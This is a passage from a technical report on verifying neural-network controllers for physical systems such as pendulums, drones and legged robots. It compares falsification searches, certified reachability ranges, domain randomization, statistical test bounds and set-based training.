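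minimise |δ − δ₀| subject to: some run of the plant with parameters δ breaks the requirement.

They call this minimum tolerance falsification. Small deviations matter most because they are the most likely to occur on a real machine.

To measure how close a run comes to failing, Zhang and colleagues write requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for timed conditions that assigns each run a margin. If a signal must stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, the margin is 2. A negative margin means a violation. An outer search tries values of δ, and for each one an inner search looks for the run with the smallest margin. Both use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws random candidates and gradually concentrates its sampling around the best ones.

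Existing falsification tools can attempt the same task in one layer by minimising the sum of margin and distance. But the search tends to drift towards larger failures, because a small deviation that only just breaks the requirement has a barely negative margin and so scores poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a heuristic for the outer search. They suspected that a controller overfits to the plant it was trained on, so they compared the worst run on the changed plant with the worst run on the nominal plant. In a driving task called CarRun, two deviations had nearly the same distance (0.190 and 0.184) and margin (0.130 and 0.125), but their worst runs had similarities of 0.900 and 0.995 to the nominal worst run. The heuristic continued in the direction of the first deviation because the car's behaviour had changed more there.

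The table gives the distance of the closest violation in three runs of each method, with 10,000 simulations per run.

| System | What may deviate | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | cart mass, pole mass, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | force, speed and steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
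| CarRun | speed and steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | vehicle mass, lead car's acceleration limits | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Two layers produced closer violations than one in every system where a comparison was possible. The heuristic helped in four systems and hurt in the other two. With only three runs per method, the small differences may be due to chance.

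The distances are normalised, and the paper's CarRun example implies that a distance of 1 is the full width of the range searched for one parameter. If so, the closest CarRun violation is as far from nominal as changing the steering response alone by about a quarter, or the speed response alone by about a fifth. Distances for different systems are not comparable because each depends on the ranges the researchers chose to search.

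Each distance is an upper bound on the tolerance because no ball of parameters around δ₀ with a larger radius can be safe. The controller may still tolerate much larger changes in another direction. The bound also applies if the parameters can vary during a run.

In the lunar lander example, the one-layer method found no violation in three runs, although one existed at a distance of 0.020. Failing to find a violation therefore does not prove that none exists. An analyst with only the one-layer result might have concluded that the controller tolerates the whole range.

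Comparing these upper bounds with certified ranges would show how much uncertainty remains, but the published results don't yet allow it. The competition also uses cart-pole and adaptive cruise control, but with different controllers, and it fixes the parameters that Zhang and colleagues vary. Computing both an upper bound and a certified range for the same network would fill this gap without a new benchmark.

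### What the tool and the controller contribute

The mountain car allows a rough division. A disturbance of w = 1 can cancel every command, and a car at rest at the bottom of the valley then stays there, so no controller can succeed at that level. The range from 0 to 1 breaks up as follows:

| Disturbance w | What is known | What might change the result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | proof for every starting state | nothing needed |
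| 0.25 to 0.5 | no proof, no failure in simulation | smaller cells, or a better search for failures |
| 0.5 to 1 | failures in simulation | possibly another controller |
| 1 and above | no controller can succeed | a stronger engine |

The second row is the gap between the two bounds. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of it to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to reduce it. The rest may be real failures that their simulations missed, since the simulations included only one kind of opposing disturbance.

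Changing the verification tool while keeping the same controller shows more clearly how much of a certified limit is due to the method. In Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum experiment with the 25 per cent torque error, most of the gain in certified area came from replacing the matrix inequality with α,β-CROWN, so the original limit was mostly due to the method. Training the controller gave a smaller gain, which does not reflect the controller's true tolerance alone, because training also favours controllers that are easy to verify.

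*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that computed sets become highly conservative as networks get larger and puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons. The competition's networks are about that size, with at most a thousand neurons. The paper's own planners have millions, so it adds a small tracking controller to keep the machine close to the planned path and verifies that controller instead. Any tolerance to disturbances then has to come from the controller.

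Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that their overestimated bounds may force training to produce a closed loop that is more robust than the bounds can certify. This would explain why simulated quadrotors that left the certified region came back.

A more precise tool would hardly help with the lunar lander, though. A violation occurs only 0.020 from the nominal parameters, so no method can certify a ball around them with a radius larger than that. To certify a larger ball, the engineer has to retrain or replace the controller.

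## Can a randomised training range stand in for a proved interval?

A training range and a certified range can both be written as "mass from 0.45 to 0.55". *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) likens domain randomization to robust control, in which engineers optimise a controller for a bounded set of plants. But training a controller on values sampled from a range does not prove that it meets its specification for every value in that range.

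| | Randomised training | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | drawn from a distribution | every plant in the set |
| Disturbances | drawn at random during the run | every signal in the set |
| Result | high average reward | no run breaks the requirement |
| Evidence | a finite number of simulated runs | an enclosure of all runs |

A reward can also express something different from the requirement. Zhang and colleagues point out that some requirements, such as coming to a stop within three seconds, are hard to express as a reward.

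A controller can score well on average and still fail on one plant in the training range. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) tested policies on 19 simulated tasks, using ten values of each uncertain parameter. On a task with a pole of unknown mass, policies trained with domain randomization scored 932 on average and 318 on the worst mass. The standard version of this task gives one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. Nine perfect scores and one of 318 average 932, so nearly all the missing points came from one of the ten masses, at the light end of the range. On a second version of the task, the average was 918 and the worst score was 57.

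Tanabe and colleagues' method trains against the plant it currently estimates to be the worst. On the second version, it raised the worst score from 57 to 356 but lowered the average from 918 to 613. Its worst case was better than domain randomization's in 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomization did better in the other six, perhaps because worst-case training is less stable. "Worst" here means the worst point on a grid, and a loop can fail between grid points.

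According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), good average performance is enough where engineers can validate that it transfers to the real machine. It can be unacceptable where safety depends on rare plants that nobody can test sufficiently.

### What 6,900 runs without a failure show

Testing after training supports a more precise claim than the average reward does. Suppose an engineer fixes the controller and then simulates N fresh runs, drawing a new plant, starting state and disturbance for each. If a run fails with probability ε, all N succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N. To rule out an ε above 0.1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.001 at ε = 0.001, which requires

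N ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,905.

The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the plant or the network. At one second per run, the test takes less than two hours for either a pendulum or a robot hand. Making the bound on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. The engineer can't reliably use the same test to choose among controllers, though. If ten controllers each fail in 0.1 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single controller.

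The result applies to the sampled distribution. When the unknowns are constant, a failure probability of 0.1 per cent may mean that every drone fails once in a thousand flights, or that one drone in a thousand fails on every flight. The owner of a particular drone cannot tell from the test which is true.

A bad combination of parameters can also be too rare to appear. If a drone fails only when all eight of its uncertain parameters are in the worst fifth of their ranges, 0.2⁸ or about 2.6 in a million plants fail. The 6,905 runs would include such a plant with a probability of less than 2 per cent. (A simulation at the right corner of the parameter set would find the failure at once.)

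The real distribution may also differ from the sampled one. Suppose the engineer draws all eight parameters uniformly, but on the real drones every parameter lies in the upper half of its range. Such drones make up 1/256 of the sample, so the guaranteed bound on their failure probability is 256 times higher, or about 26 per cent. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) notes that success depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and that most successful projects used real-world data to choose it.

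Disturbances that react to the state make the largest difference. In the overshooting loop x⁺ = −0.9x + d, with d between −1 and 1, suppose |x| must stay below 6 for ten steps from a start at zero. If d is drawn uniformly at random at each step, the loop violates this requirement in fewer than one in ten billion runs. If d always has magnitude 1 and the opposite sign to x, the loop violates it every time, and |x| reaches 6.5 at the tenth step.

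### Random pushes and chosen pushes

Random tests can also miss failures in walking robots. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a four-legged robot walking on flat ground and pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The tests used constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions and short impacts. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The researchers then trained a second network to choose the pushes based on the robot's current state, and with this adversary the robot fell every time.

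That controller had not been trained with random pushes, so Shi and colleagues trained another with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The new controller withstood stronger adversarial pushes than one trained without random forces, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall. Further training against the adversary made it even more robust.

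Their second case, a controller that a team had used in a competition for underground robots, is more favourable to randomization. The adversary could not topple it with forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet alone. It succeeded only when it combined at least two kinds of attack, such as forces on the feet and misleading speed commands. Shi and colleagues then let the controller practise against the adversary in 5 per cent of its training runs. Afterwards, a newly trained adversary could not topple the controller, which followed speed commands about as accurately as before. This is good evidence of improvement but not a proof, since a better adversary might still succeed. Human testers are not a reliable substitute for a trained adversary. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, each given five minutes to topple the simpler controller, only three succeeded.

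Wind does not respond to the robot's motion, but some other effects that an analyst includes in the disturbance w do. If the ball of the pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, the resulting error is proportional to the torque, so it changes with the controller's actions at every moment. Sloshing liquid and a person holding on to the robot also respond to its motion. Independent random forces represent such errors poorly, whereas a proof for a free disturbance covers them if they stay within its bounds.

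### Why a proof may cover too little

Those who rely on randomization can fairly reply that a proof covers only the modelled equations, and often only over a narrow range. Verification researchers concede the point about the equations. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that they generally cannot show safety if the real system differs from the model. They add that current tools do not support the complex simulated robots on which reinforcement learning is usually tested.

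The proved ranges are also often small. Several certificates cover coefficients only within 5 per cent of their nominal values, while training may vary a drone's mass by 50 per cent either way. If an operator attaches a load that makes the drone 20 per cent heavier, a proof for 5 per cent no longer applies, but the randomised controller has at least been trained on drones that heavy. Domain randomisation has also produced clear gains on hardware, as with the puck-pushing robot arm.

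A simulator is also a model, however, so missing physics is a problem for both methods. The problem is smaller for randomization, because simulators can include contact and many other effects that verification tools cannot handle. The argument about narrow ranges is stronger, and it shows that a proof can be of little practical use. But sampling doesn't guarantee anything about the plants that weren't sampled, so an engineer who needs to claim that no plant in a range fails still needs a proof for that range. Randomization may be more useful if the goal is a machine that works outdoors next month.

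### Training on sets instead of points

Engineers can also train a controller so that it is easier to verify afterwards. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), by Koller, Ladner and Althoff, introduced such a method for networks that learn from examples with known answers. Wendl and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the training goes as follows:

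1. Put a box of radius ε around the current state, and enclose all commands that the network gives on this box in a zonotope.
2. Apply the command at the centre of the zonotope to the simulated plant.
3. Adjust the network so that the central command earns more reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. At the same time, make the zonotope smaller by penalising the logarithm of its width.

The box represents errors in the state the controller receives, and the penalty makes the network respond to all of them with similar commands.

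The best-known result comes from the navigation benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, on which CORA took 2.3 seconds for the set-trained controller and 412 seconds for the ordinary one. Wendl and colleagues had found a similar advantage with CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. With NNV, they could verify only the set-trained controller, which took 32 minutes. Since these tools use different methods, the advantage is not limited to the zonotopes used in training. The competition compares only one network of each kind, though, so the exact ratio could differ for another pair.

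On other tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds. They then increased the error in the state and used CORA's reachable sets to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the reward. The set-trained controllers remained verifiable for errors up to nine times as large as the other controllers could handle. Controllers trained on individual worst-case errors did better against the attacks used in their training, but their guaranteed reward was no higher than after ordinary training. Some of this may be due to loose enclosures rather than real failures, because a low guaranteed reward does not show that any run earns so little.

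Set-based training also has drawbacks. The faster of its two variants took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, it produced a cautious controller that reached its goal later and, for small errors, had a lower guaranteed reward than less cautious controllers.

### From errors in the state to errors in the plant

None of these sets contains an uncertain mass or an outside force, so it is unclear how much of the benefit carries over to the plant. For the pendulum with T = −θ − 0.5v under continuous feedback, errors of at most ε in the angle and in the velocity change the torque by at most 1.5ε. Any outside torque of up to 1.5ε also has the same effect as some pair of state errors of at most ε each. A proof for state errors of up to 0.01 therefore also covers outside torques of up to 0.015.

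An error in motor strength can be converted to a state error in the same way. The largest torque on the benchmark's initial set is 1.275. If the motor delivers up to 10 per cent more or less than this, the torque error is at most 0.1275, which corresponds to a state error of at most 0.085.

Under this conversion, a ninefold gain in state error need not be a ninefold gain in disturbance, because set-based training favours networks that react less to a change in the state. If training halves the reaction, a given state error corresponds to half as much outside torque, so nine times the state error covers only four and a half times the torque.

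A weaker reaction can even make the closed loop less tolerant of errors in the plant. If the pendulum's controller reacts half as strongly to the angle, with T = −0.5θ − 0.5v, a steady outside torque of 0.01 tilts the pendulum by 0.04 radians instead of 0.013. The pendulum also falls over if its mass exceeds 1, whereas the limit was 2 before. The reward term in training opposes such weakening, but only to the extent that its effects appear in the training runs. For plants with more state variables, the conversion may not exist. For example, a sideways gust changes a drone's horizontal velocity directly, while the controller has to tilt the drone first to change that velocity.

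The tighter enclosure of the network does carry over. If the tool adds less error of its own in each control period, it leaves more of the margin for plant uncertainty. The set-trained controller still has to be tested with that uncertainty in the model.

A more direct approach is to include the plant in the sets used for training. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) penalises growth in the closed loop's reachable sets from an uncertain initial state. If an engineer added the mass to the state as a constant, the penalty would also act on the spread caused by an unknown mass. The counterexamples that Junnarkar and colleagues use in training already include plant uncertainty. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies set-based training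 to barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

### Train widely, prove the core, search in between

The two methods work well together if each covers a different range. For a drone with a nominal mass of 1.4 kg, an engineer might train on masses from 0.7 to 2.1 kg and include an adversary in a small share of the runs. After training, the engineer fixes the network and finds the largest range that a tool can certify, say 1.33 to 1.47 kg. A search for the closest violation, such as Zhang and colleagues' method, shows where failures begin between the certified range and the limits of the training range. The drone can fly near people only when its mass is in the certified range, and carry heavier loads where a crash would hurt nobody.

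The training range should contain only plausible plants, especially if training looks for the worst case. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports that such a method did poorly on a simulated four-legged robot, and suggests that the range was too wide, since a robot with almost no mass or friction moves chaotically.

A proof can also reduce the number of test runs. Suppose that 90 per cent of the plants in the chosen distribution lie in the certified range, and that the proof and the simulator use the same equations, requirement, starting states and disturbance bounds. To show that the total failure probability is at most 0.1 per cent, the engineer then only has to show that it is at most 1 per cent among the remaining plants, which takes 688 successful runs at the same confidence. But if the distribution is uniform from 0.7 to 2.1 kg, the certified range contains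 only a tenth of the plants, and the proof saves only about 700 of the 6,905 runs needed without it.

This plan is harder to carry out if the network has a memory. Controllers trained on wide ranges benefit from one, but the competition covers only feed-forward networks, which have none. To verify a controller with a memory, a tool has to treat each value in that memory as a further state variable, and an LSTM may have hundreds. The engineer can give up some adaptability and use a small feed-forward network, or keep the memory and verify a simpler backup controller that takes over before the drone leaves the states for which the proof holds. Retraining either network to fix a failure changes its weights, so the engineer has to repeat the proof.
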